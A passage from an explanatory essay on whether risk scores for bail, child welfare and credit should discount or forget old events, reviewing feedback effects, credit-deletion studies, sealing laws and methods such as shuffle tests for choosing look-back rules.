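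Changes in crime and in policing contributed about equally to the difference in arrests, according to an earlier analysis that Montana and colleagues cite. In Chicago, drug arrests fell by 90% between 1995 and 2020, and arrests for disorder fell by nearly 100%. Children's exposure to lead also fell sharply. Leaving drug arrests out of the models barely changed the size of the error, so drug policing alone can't explain the error. Sampson adds that arrests fell most among the most disadvantaged, particularly poor black youth. An out-of-date model could therefore harm them most, even though its errors affect every racial group.

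Any score built from data assumes exchangeability between people, as well as between one person's events. It assumes that the person in front of the judge has the same probability of the outcome as someone in the data who gave the same answers. The Chicago results contradict this for people born ten years apart, so people may be exchangeable within a birth cohort at most.

The problem would remain even if each person had a fixed propensity and the order of their events carried no information. In the earlier calculations, propensities to miss court followed a Beta(1,4) distribution with a mean of 20%, and three misses in ten court dates gave an estimate of 27%. If the next cohort's propensities follow a Beta(1,9) distribution with a mean of 10%, the same record gives (1 + 3)/(10 + 10), or 20%. Using the older cohort's distribution to score someone in the younger cohort would therefore overestimate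 their risk by a third.

Changes in policing can also affect how strongly an arrest indicates high risk. Suppose 10% of each cohort is high-risk, and 60% of that group has been arrested by age 19. In a period of heavy policing, 20% of everyone else has been arrested by then too, so only a quarter of those arrested are high-risk. If lighter policing lowers that 20% to 5%, more than half are. An arrest from the period of heavy policing should then carry less weight, even if nobody's propensity has changed since. This would justify discounting events from particular years rather than all events more than a certain number of years old.

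A window on past events adapts to such changes better than a lifetime count. If police halve the number of arrests, two-year counts will reflect the new rate after two years, while lifetime counts will reflect the old one for decades. But the points for each item stay the same until someone refits them. Montana and colleagues suggest updating the score often and giving older cases less weight in the data used to build it. This decay weight would apply to the people in the data instead of to one person's events.

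Their sample was a cross-section of Chicago's children, whereas most pretrial scores cover defendants and look only a few months ahead. The error could be smaller for those scores, and the researchers call for a test on people with criminal records. Many of the declines in arrests have since stopped or reversed, so a model fitted to the mid-1990s cohort might instead underestimate the risk of the next cohort.

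### Decisions that create the next event

A court's decisions can add to the record used in later scores. Dobbie, Goldin and Yang found that detaining people before trial made them more likely to be convicted. Suppose a judge detains a 30-year-old with no record, who pleads guilty to a nonviolent misdemeanour and gets a 20-day sentence. At the next arrest, the PSA adds 1 point for the misdemeanour and 2 for the incarceration, which raises the new-arrest score from 1 to 3. The conviction also raises the FTA score from 1 to 2. If the judge had released the person and the court had dismissed the case, both scores would still be 1. These points never expire, so the first judge's decision affects every later score.

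Laufer's *Modeling Feedback Effects in Repeat-Use Risk Assessments* models this process with Pólya's urn, which starts with one ball marked "high risk" and one marked "low risk". Each draw gives the person's label at one assessment and adds a ball of the same kind, so a high-risk label makes another more likely at the next assessment. For instance, the person may lose a job because of stricter supervision.

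Everyone starts with the same 50% chance of getting a high-risk label, but after many assessments a quarter of people have a chance above 75% and a quarter have a chance below 25%. Stronger feedback widens the spread. If each label adds only a tenth of a ball, nearly everyone stays between 25% and 75%. If it adds ten balls, about nine in ten people end up outside that range.

A standard validation study wouldn't detect this. Someone whose urn holds 70% high-risk balls has a 70% chance of a high-risk label at the next assessment, so the urn's predictions are perfectly calibrated at every step. Laufer therefore criticises validation studies that follow people for a year or two after a single assessment.

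Laufer also argues that a tiny bias between groups can grow over repeated assessments. It grows if it recurs at each assessment, but not if it affects only the starting point. In Pólya's urn, the expected next chance always equals the current one, so if one group starts with a 52% chance and another with 50%, their averages stay two points apart however many balls we draw. But if the first group faces an extra two percentage points at *every* assessment, the gap at the tenth is about five points.

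Laufer notes that the model doesn't quite fit the PSA, because the order of events doesn't matter in the urn, but the PSA gives more points for recent missed court dates. Dropping old events can weaken the feedback. Suppose the urn keeps its two starting balls but only the ten most recent additions. Someone with ten high-risk labels in a row has an 11 in 12 chance of another, so the average wait for a low-risk label is twelve assessments. In the original urn, that chance would keep rising with each further high-risk label.

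The starting balls represent whatever affects the decision apart from past labels, such as the current charge. Without them, anyone with ten labels of the same kind would keep getting that label forever. Forgetting old events can therefore free people from an early label only if the decision also depends on something other than past labels.

The urn model shows only what could happen, because Laufer's results come from simulations. It assumes that a high-risk label always raises the chance of another. Some decisions lower that chance, at least for a while, since a person in jail can't miss court or get arrested on the street. Emanuel and Ho's trial found no sign that missed court dates led to new cases, although it could easily have failed to detect a moderate effect.

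### "Ever" items in a child-welfare score

Some of the broadest "ever" items come from child welfare. When someone reports possible child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a call screener decides whether to investigate. The county has used a score to advise screeners since August 2016 (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*). The score runs from 1 to 20 and estimates the chance that the county will place the child in foster care within two years.

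The score has used whether anyone in the household has ever been in the county jail, on juvenile probation or eligible for certain public benefits. A parent who spent a night in jail at 19 and was never convicted is still marked at 45. *The Devil is in the Details*, the ACLU's audit of a version in use in 2021, describes families with these items as "marked in perpetuity" and calculates how common each item was among households reported between 2010 and 2014.

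| Item | Households with a black member | Other households | Gap in percentage points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ever in the county jail | 65% | 40% | 25 | 1.6 |
| Ever on juvenile probation | 27% | 9% | 18 | 3.0 |
| Ever eligible for benefits | 97% | 80% | 17 | 1.2 |

The probation and benefits items have almost the same gap between groups but very different ratios. Benefits are so common that the item hardly distinguishes the groups, just as an "ever" item hardly distinguishes lightly from heavily policed groups after thirty years.

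Large families are more likely to have these items because one person is enough to mark the whole household. If each person has a 20% chance of a past jail stay, 36% of two-person households and 67% of five-person households will have the item. The county also uses the highest score of any child in the household. In most cases where that score is 18 or more, the county investigates unless a supervisor overrides the rule.

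The auditors then refitted the score without any of the ever items. Its AUC fell from 0.739 to 0.737, meaning it would rank about two fewer pairs correctly out of every 1,000. The items therefore add almost nothing to accuracy beyond the rest of the county's data, which covers about 800 variables.

Removing the ever items also does fairly little to narrow the racial gap. Among reports involving five or more people, the original score would have recommended investigating 47.4% of households with a black member and 30% of others. Without the ever items, that 17.4-point gap falls to 15.6 points, so about nine-tenths of it remains. The audit makes a good case that the county could drop the items with little loss, but it tested only complete removal. An item for jail in the past five years might have kept the useful part of the information while no longer counting older jail stays against families.

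The developers have not directly answered the finding about ever items, though they and the county responded to other questions in the Associated Press' *Here's how an AI tool may flag parents with disabilities* (2023). The article also reports that the county declined to answer detailed questions about the ACLU's criticisms. County officials have said that the score helps them use as much information as possible and draws only on records that social workers can already see. In Los Angeles, however, the same developers left criminal history out of a similar tool because of community concerns about racial bias. When asked about the inconsistency, they pointed to their published methods.

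The county's broader defence, set out in Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2017), is that not using the tool would raise ethical problems, because the tool was more accurate than existing decisions. The ethicists it had consulted held the same view. Two of the tool's developers later co-wrote *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2024), which found that the tool had reduced the gaps between black and white children in investigations and removals. *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2023), which the county commissioned, also found smaller racial differences after the tool and related policy changes were introduced.

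These results and the audit don't contradict each other. The evaluations compare decisions made with the tool to decisions made without it, while the audit compares the tool with a version that lacks the ever items. The tool could therefore be fairer than unaided screeners but less fair than the version without those items. Screeners may also account for some of the improvement. The audit cites research by Cheng and colleagues, who found that screeners' departures from the tool's advice made racial gaps smaller than strict adherence would have.

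The auditors also worry about feedback, since the score influences which families the county investigates and so which children it removes. According to the county's *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), investigators and caseworkers never see the score, so it can't bias their judgement about whether to remove a child. But the score still affects which families they visit, and it uses a family's earlier reports and child-welfare records. If the county investigates a family because of an old jail stay, the family can therefore acquire a newer record, which could raise its score the next time someone calls.

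## Should a score forget an event that still predicts?

There can be good reasons to leave an old event out of a score even if it still improves predictions, but the worse predictions will harm someone. When Chile hid the default records of 2.8 million people, people without defaults borrowed less, especially poorer ones. In US car lending, by contrast, deleting old bankruptcies seems to do very little harm overall. Courts don't charge defendants for risk, so leaving out old events does different kinds of harm there.

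### Reasons to forget and reasons to remember

Most people accept that punishment should end. If a prison term from decades ago still adds points to someone's score, the old offence can help send them back to jail, even though no judge included that in the original sentence.

A lifetime item, such as the PSA's permanent point for an old missed hearing, also gives people no way to regain a clean score. And an old act may not reflect a person's character now. This can be true of most people in a group even when the group's average risk is higher. In New York, for example, most people whose only warrants were more than five years old still came to court.

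The US Congress heard similar arguments in 1969 and 1970, when it debated time limits on credit reports. As Elul and Gottardi recount in *Bankruptcy* (2014), supporters of the limits said that people needed a fresh start, that old information might be less reliable, and that computers had limited storage. Storage is no longer a problem, and lenders have little reason to want old information if it is unreliable, so only the fresh start is a reason to delete information that still predicts.

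Opponents replied that deletion would weaken the incentive to repay, make fraud easier, lead lenders to tighten credit, and force honest borrowers to subsidise dishonest ones. To illustrate the subsidy, suppose 100 people with an old default have a 10% risk of another, and 900 people without one have a 2% risk. A lender who can't tell the two groups apart sees an average risk of 2.8%. If the lender prices every loan at that average, the 900 pay for 40% more risk than they pose.

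The lender may also look for a substitute for the missing record, such as the applicant's neighbourhood. Someone who has always repaid then pays more because their neighbours haven't. This is a serious objection to forgetting, because the lender is now guessing from whom a person resembles instead of judging what they did.

### Does an old conviction make a new crime worse?

Even if old convictions predicted nothing, some philosophers would still count them at sentencing. In the Robina Institute's sourcebook, the criminologist Julian Roberts describes a disagreement among people who think punishment should match blame. Some hold that earlier crimes don't affect blame for the current one, since the person has already been punished for them. Others think repeat offenders deserve more punishment because they failed to deal with the causes of their offending.

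The legal philosopher Andreas von Hirsch takes a position in between. He argues that a first offence deserves a discount because ordinary people sometimes lapse, and a decent system makes some allowance for that. The discount shrinks with each new conviction until it is gone. If a crime deserves twelve months, a first offender might get eight, a second-time offender ten, and someone convicted for the third or tenth time the full twelve. Roberts has argued against this view because he thinks someone who offends again after a court has formally condemned their conduct is more to blame, much as someone who planned a crime is.

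These theories have different implications for old convictions. If the discount is for a lapse, a second offence after twenty clean years looks like another lapse, so there is a good case for restoring it. If repeat offenders are to blame for not dealing with the causes of their offending, twenty clean years suggest this person did deal with them. Roberts's view gives less reason to forget a conviction, since people remember being convicted. But his sourcebook chapter notes that most retributive theories limit how much a record can add to a sentence.

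Of the 18 sentencing systems in the sourcebook, 12 give no explicit reason for counting prior convictions, which makes it hard to decide when a conviction should stop counting. The federal guidelines give several reasons, including greater blame and greater risk, but these don't settle the question either.

Pretrial detention isn't meant to be punishment, and the court presumes that the defendant is innocent of the new charge. The only justification for keeping an old conviction in a pretrial score is therefore its predictive value, not how much blame a repeat offender deserves.

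### Incentives before and after a failure

Elul and Gottardi built a model to test the argument that deletion discourages repayment. Borrowers need a loan of 1 for a project that returns 3 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Safe borrowers always succeed. In the paper's numerical example, risky borrowers succeed 43% of the time if they make an effort, which costs them 0.15, and about 33% of the time if they don't. Lenders can't see a borrower's type or effort.

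Since safe borrowers never fail, one default proves that a borrower is risky. A lender who knows this must ask for a repayment of 1/0.43, or 2.33, to break even, which leaves the borrower 0.67 after a success. Effort raises the chance of success by about ten percentage points, so it is worth only 0.065 to the borrower, which is less than it costs, and the borrower won't make it. Without effort the project returns slightly less than 1 on average, so nobody will lend. After one failure, the person can never borrow again, even though the project would be worth funding if they made the effort.

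Suppose the credit bureau erases the default, and the borrower rejoins a pool in which half the people are safe. The lender can break even at a repayment of 1.40, which leaves the borrower 1.60 after a success. Effort is now worth 0.155, slightly more than it costs. The borrower also has a clean record to protect, which is another reason to make the effort.

But borrowers who expect deletion have less to fear from a first default. In general, a risky borrower makes the effort if

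(h − l) × [R − r + β(V₁ − qV₀)] ≥ c.

Here h and l are the chances of success with and without effort, R is the project's return, r is the repayment and c is the cost of effort. V₁ is the value of future borrowing after a success, V₀ is its value if the record stays as it is, and β is the discount factor. The chance that the bureau erases a failure is q. Raising q reduces the borrower's loss from failure, so it shrinks the left-hand side. It also keeps more risky borrowers in the pool, which raises r for everyone.

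Some forgetting always increases total welfare if people are easy to motivate, but no amount does if they are very hard to motivate. When 5% of new borrowers are safe, the best chance of immediate deletion (q) in the example is 63.5%. Deleting records after a fixed time has similar effects. With the example's discount factor of 0.95, deletion after nine periods weakens incentives about as much as a 63% chance of immediate deletion. Keeping no record at all is best only under quite narrow conditions.

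The argument also assumes that borrowers who make an effort can still default through bad luck. If effort guaranteed success, every default would be due to a lack of effort, and forgetting would never help. No lender would choose to ignore useful information, so Elul and Gottardi conclude that forgetting requires a law.

### A rating designed to motivate

A rating can give events less weight as they age, instead of deleting a record all at once. Hörner and Lambert (2021), in *Motivational Ratings*, worked out which weights would make a worker try hardest. In the standard model they use, employers can't observe ability or effort directly. Employers pay more to workers who seem able, so workers try hard to look able.

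The best rating is a weighted sum of past results, with two parts that evolve separately. In an earlier version of the paper, Hörner and Lambert explain that one part reflects the rater's belief about the worker and the other the worker's preferences. A rating designed only to predict would need just the first part.

Oddly, more effort today can lower some future ratings in this model. For example, a rating might be three times this year's result minus last year's. A good year then raises the current rating but lowers the next one. Such a rating might motivate a worker who cares mainly about the near future, but it would be a strange way to predict their performance. The weights that motivate people best can therefore differ from the weights that predict best. Defendants don't earn wages for looking reliable, so the model doesn't show how long a court should count a missed hearing.

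### Deleted records in the US and Sweden

In *What Happens When Information Leaves a Market?*, Musto (2004) followed the credit reports of 44,353 Americans with a past bankruptcy. Bureaus must remove a bankruptcy after ten years whatever the person has done since, so a jump in scores in the tenth year, but not in neighbouring years, is probably due to the removal. The people who had rebuilt their credit the most overtook another 19% of the general population in credit score, and their credit-card limits rose by about $1,800. People with low scores gained almost nothing, presumably because the rest of their reports still looked bad.

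The gains didn't last. People who had lost the bankruptcy flag scored about 6 points higher by April 1996 than their July 1994 scores predicted, but about 8 points lower by September 1997, when they also had more debt and more missed payments than predicted. These differences are small on a scale from 300 to 850, but they support Musto's view that deletion led lenders to give some people too much credit. Elul and Gottardi accept the evidence but not the conclusion that the law is harmful. In their model too, people with erased defaults are riskier than others with the same score, but lending to them can still be worthwhile.

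Deleting past events can also redistribute money at little overall cost. *Data and Welfare in Credit Markets* (2022) estimates that removing bankruptcy flags in US car lending transfers about $19 million a year to people with past bankruptcies. The cost to society is about $598,000, or roughly three cents per dollar transferred. Other borrowers pay for the transfer, and these estimates don't settle whether that is fair.

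In Sweden, the main credit bureau used to delete missed payments at the end of the calendar year in which they became three years old. From October 2003, it deleted them exactly three years after they occurred, which cut the average time on record from three and a half years to three. In *Should Defaults Be Forgotten?*, Bos and Nakamura (2014) compared people whose last missed payment was in early 2000 with people whose last one was a year later. The first group waited about five months longer for a clean record.

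Lenders responded to the new rule by demanding better credit scores. Among pawnshop borrowers, the larger of two samples, people who had a shorter wait for deletion were more likely to default again one to two years afterward. Fear of a future penalty can't easily explain this difference, because by then both groups faced the same three-year rule. Bos and Nakamura suggest people learn how long the penalty lasts from their own experience. Sorting could also explain the difference, since the group with the longer wait had to go longer without another missed payment.

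In Sweden as a whole, new defaults fell slightly and unsecured lending rose. Lending was already rising before the change, so this is weak evidence that the new rule helped. Bos and Nakamura, unlike Musto, found no sign that credit scores eventually fell below their level before deletion. This may be because a Swedish record could come from a forgotten parking ticket, which is weaker evidence about a person than a bankruptcy. *Should Defaults Be Forgotten* (2012), an earlier version of the study, reports that fewer than 27% of people defaulted again within two years of deletion.

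Credit records can also affect people's jobs. Bos, Breza and Liberman, in *The Labor Market Effects of Credit Market Information*, estimate that an extra year of bad credit information cost Swedes at the margins of the job market about $1,000 in wages. But *Bad Credit No Problem* finds that removing US bankruptcy flags had no effect on employment or earnings. Flags that had disappeared from reports still predicted trouble with credit but didn't predict how people did at work. That may be a reason to hide a record from employers even when it is useful to lenders.

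### Who paid in Chile

In February 2012, a Chilean law made credit bureaus stop reporting existing defaults for anyone who owed no more than 2.5 million pesos (about $5,000) in total. This affected 21% of adults. People didn't have to repay the debts first, and the bureaus recorded new defaults as usual. Banks could still see defaults on bank loans, but not on debts to shops or utility companies.

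To find out who gained and who lost, Liberman, Neilson and colleagues (2019), in *The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion*, predicted each borrower's risk of default with and without the deleted records. They then compared people whose predicted risk changed by at least 15% with those whose risk hardly changed. Borrowing in these groups had moved in parallel before the law. The table shows what happened in the six months after it.

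| | Predicted risk rose | Predicted risk fell |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 2.1 million | 608,000 |
| Average change in predicted risk | +22% | −29% |
| Change in new borrowing | −6.4% | +11.8% |
| Average change per person | −14,000 pesos (about $28) | +17,000 pesos (about $34) |

Across the two groups, borrowing fell by 3.5%. Almost nobody in the group that lost had a bank default, and the effects were largest among poorer borrowers. The median interest rate on small loans rose from 26% to about 31%, while rates on large loans didn't change. Liberman and colleagues had no data on individual interest rates, so they can't show exactly who paid more. But most new loans went to people without defaults, which suggests that many of them paid higher rates.

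Adverse selection can make the loss worse. When interest rates rise, some of the safest borrowers stop borrowing, which makes the remaining pool riskier and pushes rates up further. In the study's main calculation, the deletion increased the welfare loss from adverse selection by 66%. The result depends on lenders' profit margins, and if margins on risky borrowers were very high, the deletion could leave welfare unchanged or improve it.

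The study can't show whether the promise of deletion discourages repayment, because the law covered only defaults that had already happened. But Chile had passed a similar law in 2002, so some borrowers may have expected another.

In Chile, restricting credit information hurt the kinds of people the policy was meant to help, but this isn't a general rule. Seth Zimmerman, who worked on the study, said in Chicago Booth's *Why Wiping People's Credit History Hurts the Most Vulnerable* that such restrictions often have this effect. In 2017, US bureaus removed public records other than bankruptcies from credit reports. *The Equilibrium Effect of Information in Consumer Credit Markets* finds no significant change in total credit and a net gain for people with low scores. However, credit shifted away from people without such records in the parts of the market where the records were most common.

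### When employers can't see a record

Hiding criminal records can lead employers to guess who has one. "Ban the box" laws stop employers from asking about convictions on the first application form. Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr tested the effect by sending about 15,000 fictitious applications to employers in New Jersey and New York City before and after such laws took effect. At companies that had asked about records, white applicants originally got 7% more callbacks than similar black applicants. After the companies removed the question, the gap grew to 43%.

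The evidence on actual jobs is less clear. Jennifer Doleac and Benjamin Hansen estimated that these laws reduced employment among young black men without a college degree by 3.4 percentage points. Anne Burton and David Wasser later corrected errors in how that study classified the laws, and found a similar effect in one national survey but no clear effect in a larger one.

A time limit on reporting convictions should lead to less guessing than a ban on asking about them, because employers can still see recent ones. If a clean report means no convictions for eight years, it still counts in an applicant's favor, whatever their race.

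### Sealing laws and credit amnesties

Several US states now seal old convictions automatically. Under New York's Clean Slate Act, in force since November 2024, a misdemeanour becomes eligible for sealing after three years and most felonies after eight, counting from release or, if there was no jail term, from sentencing. A new conviction restarts the waiting period, so this is a gap rule. Sex offences and most of the gravest felonies never qualify. The courts have until November 2027 to seal the records that are already eligible.

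It isn't clear how much sealing a record helps people find work. In Michigan, J.J. Prescott and Sonja Starr found that wages rose by more than a fifth within a year among people who successfully applied to have a conviction set aside. But only 6.5% of eligible people did so within five years, and they may have applied when they were already looking for better jobs. Agan and colleagues later studied several laws that clear records, including some that do so automatically, and found no average improvement in employment. One explanation is that by the time a record is cleared, it has already kept the person out of work for years.

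Some credit schemes delete a default when the borrower repays the debt. In December 2025, the People's Bank of China announced a one-time amnesty for overdue personal debts of up to 10,000 yuan each (about $1,400) from 2020 to 2025. Credit reports stop showing these debts only if the borrower repaid them in full by 31 March 2026. Norway and Finland routinely delete defaults on repayment, according to Bos and Nakamura. Tying deletion to repayment gives people who have already defaulted a reason to pay, which Chile's law did not.

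### What carries over to pretrial scores

Lenders can adjust interest rates when a score leaves out old events, but courts using New York's pretrial score have no such option, so the omission helps some defendants and hurts others. On the 2014 figures, ignoring warrants more than five years old understates the risk of missing court by about four percentage points for people who have only warrants that old, and overstates it by about one point for people who have never had a warrant.

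If a score forgets an event that still predicts, a lender would charge people with clean records more. In a court that releases people at either level of risk, those with clean records may lose nothing. If forgetting leads the court to release more people, there will be some extra missed hearings or new crimes, which harm courts, witnesses and victims. If the court instead becomes stricter to prevent this, it will detain some people with clean records whom it would otherwise have released.

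Safe borrowers can leave when credit gets expensive, and this adverse selection was one of the main sources of harm in Chile. It doesn't arise in court, because defendants can't decline to be scored when a score gets less accurate. Because they can't avoid the consequences of a record by going elsewhere, the moral case for giving them a way out of it is also stronger.

The concern about weaker incentives probably matters less in court too. Few defendants are likely to know how many points a missed hearing adds or when the points expire, and a warrant is a more immediate threat. The reminder trials also suggest that many people miss court because they forget, which a permanent mark won't prevent. Elul and Gottardi's fresh start has only a partial counterpart in court. A released defendant can build a record of attended hearings, but someone in jail, like a borrower nobody will lend to, has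 no chance to show that they have changed.

Together, these differences make forgetting an old event easier to defend in pretrial scores than in lending, provided that the event adds little to accuracy. The case for forgetting a violent conviction that still predicts violence is weaker, because doing so may harm a stranger.

Judges can also see old convictions that a score leaves out. New York's Clean Slate Act, for example, lets courts and prosecutors see sealed convictions in a new criminal case. If a law hid old records from judges too, they might rely more on a defendant's race or neighbourhood, as some employers seem to do when they can't see records. But judges would still know the current charge and the recent record, so they would have less to guess about than an employer with only an application form.

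## How should a look-back rule be chosen and tested?

To test a look-back rule, a court can fit a model that uses only the number of past events and the time at risk, then check whether adding the dates of those events reduces its errors on later cases. If it does, the court still has to choose the form of the rule and the date from which to count. If several rules predict about equally well, the court can pick the fairest and clearest one.

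### With and without dates

The test needs the date of every hearing, arrest and stay in custody. A database that keeps only totals, such as "three prior FTAs", isn't enough. With the dates in hand, there are four steps:

1. Split the cases by time, for example by fitting the model to arrests from 2022 to 2024 and setting aside those from 2025.
2. Fit a model with the number of past events, the time at risk and whatever else the score will include, such as age.
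3. Add timing terms, such as the number of misses in the past two years or the time since the latest one, and fit the model again.
4. Compare the two models' errors on the cases set aside.

For missed court dates, the model in step 2 should include a ratio such as (1 + k)/(5 + n), where k is the number of misses and n is the number of hearings. Using separate terms for misses and hearings instead can make timing look useful when it isn't.

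One common measure of error is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where a miss counts as 1 and an attended date as 0. In the earlier example, 10 of 100 people like Early and 50 of 100 people like Late miss their next date. Predicting 30% for everyone gives a Brier score of 0.21. Predicting 10% for the first group and 50% for the second lowers it to 0.17.

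Every defendant also needs the same length of follow-up, because a longer case gives them more chances to miss a hearing. In Kentucky, the pretrial period averages 109 days but can last three or four years. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2020) therefore predicts new offences over fixed periods of six months and two years. It also reports that models built in Kentucky or in Broward County, Florida, tended to do worse in the other place, so a court should run the test on its own cases.

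Splitting cases by time is harder when outcomes take years to observe. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) built new versions of a score used in Catalan prisons to predict whether someone will return to prison within five years, and tested them on people released in 2019. For many people released between 2015 and 2018, the five years had not passed by then, so the training data for those years included only people who had already returned. About 55% of people in the training data returned to prison, compared with 29% of people in the test data. This method sorted people into two groups more accurately than the alternatives they tried, but a model that learned probabilities from such data would overestimate risk. Pretrial outcomes are usually known much sooner, so a court can leave out cases with incomplete follow-up.

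A harder problem is that courts observe missed dates only among people they release. Suppose judges detain most people with recent misses and release only those with a steady job or a supportive family. The people released will be more likely to appear in court than others with the same record, so the test will understate how strongly recent misses predict future ones.

### The shuffle test

A shuffle test checks, without assuming a particular window, whether the order of events matters. For court dates, we keep each person's hearing dates and randomly reassign which hearings they missed. For arrests, we draw new dates at random from the days the person was at risk, so that none falls during a prison term. The number of events, the time at risk and the outcome stay the same. We then refit the model to the shuffled records and check whether it predicts worse on shuffled test cases than the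 original model did on real ones.

After shuffling, Early and Late each have a 47% chance of no misses among their latest two dates, so a two-year window can no longer separate them. Its AUC falls from 0.74 to about 0.5.

If events are exchangeable, including the one the court wants to predict, their true order is equivalent to a random shuffle. A court could test this by shuffling the records 199 times. If the events are exchangeable, there is a 1 in 200 chance that the model does better with the true order than with all 199 shuffles. If accuracy doesn't fall after shuffling, the order carried no information that this kind of model could use with this much data.

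Refitting matters because a model can come to rely on order even when it could predict just as well without it. *EBES* (2024), a benchmark for models of event histories, tested a neural network with and without refitting. On a retail dataset, shuffling the test records without refitting lowered accuracy by 2.25%. Refitting the network to shuffled histories with the timestamps removed gave accuracy 0.5% higher than with the original data, a difference small enough to be chance. For intensive-care records, the losses were 4.24% without refitting and 1.25% with it, so order did matter there, but testing without refitting overstated how much.

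The shuffle must also change only the timing of events. *NECA* (2026), on predicting deterioration in intensive care, reports a test that gave event times to patients who had never had the event, so, as the paper acknowledges, the drop in performance can't be due to timing alone. Shuffling in large blocks can change too little, because it leaves the order within each block intact. In *Longer Records, Broader Invariance* (2026), which used records of people's behaviour, shuffling five-day blocks hurt prediction, but the advantage of the true order was 1.6 to 3 times larger at daily resolution.

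Results vary between kinds of data. *ETH-TraceBench* (2026) found no consistent benefit from knowing the order of events within financial transactions. *How to model Human Actions distribution with Event Sequence Data* (2025) found that in retail and banking, which events occurred mattered more than their order. These results can't show whether the order of missed hearings matters, but they are a good reason for a court to test it.

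### Simple counts against models with full histories

Machine-learning models can use every event and its date, so comparing a simple rule with them can show how much the rule misses. In recent tests, mostly on health records, they have often predicted no better than simple counts.

*Count-Based Approaches Remain Strong* (Gao, Wolpin and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of predicting eight outcomes from hospital records, including readmission and first diagnoses of several diseases. The simplest models counted each type of diagnosis and drug separately for the past year and for all earlier years. When predictions were made at each patient's earliest prediction date, the count models had the highest AUC for five outcomes and a system of language models had the highest for the other three. A neural network trained on dated records didn't have the highest AUC for any outcome. In one of the count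 models, the five most influential features all came from the past year. This supports splitting counts by how long ago events happened, although the study didn't test a model that used a single lifetime count for each type of event.

Even undated yes-or-no items can predict well. Aslam, Chapman and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Clinical Data Infrastructure and Comparative ML Evaluation for Hospitalisation Risk Prediction*, used the records of 570,125 older patients in the UK to build models of emergency hospital admission. On the test set, a regression on undated conditions and prescriptions had an AUC of 0.733, compared with 0.702 for a neural network that used dates and a decay weight. But the network had the higher AUC in earlier cross-validation, 0.712 compared with 0.705, so the ranking isn't very stable.

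Doctors in the UK often record a lasting condition only once, when they diagnose it. A decay weight then gives the condition less weight as the record ages, even though the patient still has it. Aslam and colleagues suggest this may have hurt the network's performance. The network used the order of events, since shuffling them without refitting made its results worse on most measures, but it still performed worse than the model without dates.

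*Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) compares models built on population registers in a Dutch competition to predict who would have a child within three years. A combination of decision trees scored 0.59 on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed births and false alarms. A language model and a neural network trained on life histories each scored 0.57.

One exception is *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026), which reports that a model using sequences of test results beat simpler ones on six of eight outcomes, with AUC gains of 0.01 to 0.11. Another is *LifeSentence*, in which Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on the dated life events of about 65,000 people in Germany. It correctly predicted both the next event and the person's age at that event 35.3% of the time, against 15.0%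 for the best alternative, which used decision trees. Dates help predict when something will happen, and the model also had general knowledge about human lives from its earlier training. Three neural networks without that training did worse than the decision trees.

There is less evidence from criminal justice. *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (2025) describes a model that predicts who will return to jail. Of the 100 people it ranked as highest risk, more than 80% had left jail within the past 60 days, compared with fewer than 10% of everyone else. Because recency overlaps with the number of stays, this comparison doesn't show how much recency adds beyond that number.

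A court can reasonably start by counting past events in a few bands, grouped by how long ago they happened, and use a more complex model as a check. If the complex model does much better on later cases, the simple rule is missing useful information, though not necessarily about dates.

### Windows, bins, decay weights and gap rules

A hard window is easy to explain and to check by hand, but an event's weight drops suddenly at the cutoff, as it does at the PSA's two-year line. Bins replace one large drop with several smaller ones. A decay weight falls gradually. With a two-year half-life, it falls from 0.84 at six months to 0.07 at seven and a half years. Even so, the person can still move to a lower risk level on a particular day.

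Decay weights are awkward to calculate by hand, but yearly bins can approximate them closely. With the same half-life, a clerk could give an event 8 points in its first year, then 6, 4, 3 and 2 points in the next four years, and 1 point in each later year until the event is nine years old. The points for an event never drop by more than 2 from one year to the next.

Under a gap rule, one new event can make the whole record count again. The table shows someone who missed court six, seven and eight years ago and then misses another court date today.

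| Rule | Before the new miss | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime count | 3 | 4 |
| Five-year window | 0 | 1 |
| Bins: 2 points if under two years old, 1 point if two to ten | 3 | 5 |
| Decay weight, two-year half-life | 0.28 | 1.28 |
| Five-year gap rule | 0 | 4 |

The jump from 0 to 4 makes sense if people tend to stop for good. In the earlier stopping model, someone with four events in the first two years and none in the next eight has an expected rate of 0.01 a year. A fifth event at year ten shows that they hadn't stopped and raises their expected rate to 0.44. For someone whose first event comes at year ten, the rate is only 0.13, so the old events matter again. If propensities drift instead, old events remain weak evidence after a new one, and a decay weight fits better. Some gap rules, such as Michigan's, avoid reviving old events by permanently excluding those before the gap.

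A designer who doesn't know which process is at work can use the data to estimate how much an event should count as it ages. One way is to include separate items for misses in the past year, two years, five years and ten years. An event from last month adds points on all four items, and one from seven years ago adds points only on the last. If the model allows no negative points, an older event can never count for more than a newer one. Singh and Castillo used a similar constraint to ensure that progress in prison could never raise someone's score.

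### What discounting costs when people don't change

If someone's propensity is stable, discounting old events throws away good evidence. Suppose the person has one court date a year, and w is the weight on each date. The weighted average is as precise as an equally weighted average of

(sum of w)² / (sum of w²)

dates. If each date has ω times the weight of the next one, the weights of an unlimited record add up to 1/(1 − ω), and their squares to 1/(1 − ω²). The formula then simplifies to (1 + ω)/(1 − ω). At a yearly discount of 0.8, this is 1.8/0.2, or 9. Even an endless record is worth only nine equally weighted observations. (The weights themselves add up to 5, which is what matters when combining the record with a prior.)

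The next table shows the standard error, a measure of the typical error in the estimate, for someone who always has a 20% chance of missing court.

| Length of record | Standard error, equal weights | What the record is worth at a 0.8 discount | Standard error, 0.8 discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 18 points | 4.6 observations | 19 points |
| 10 years | 13 points | 7.3 observations | 15 points |
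| 40 years | 6 points | 9.0 observations | 13 points |

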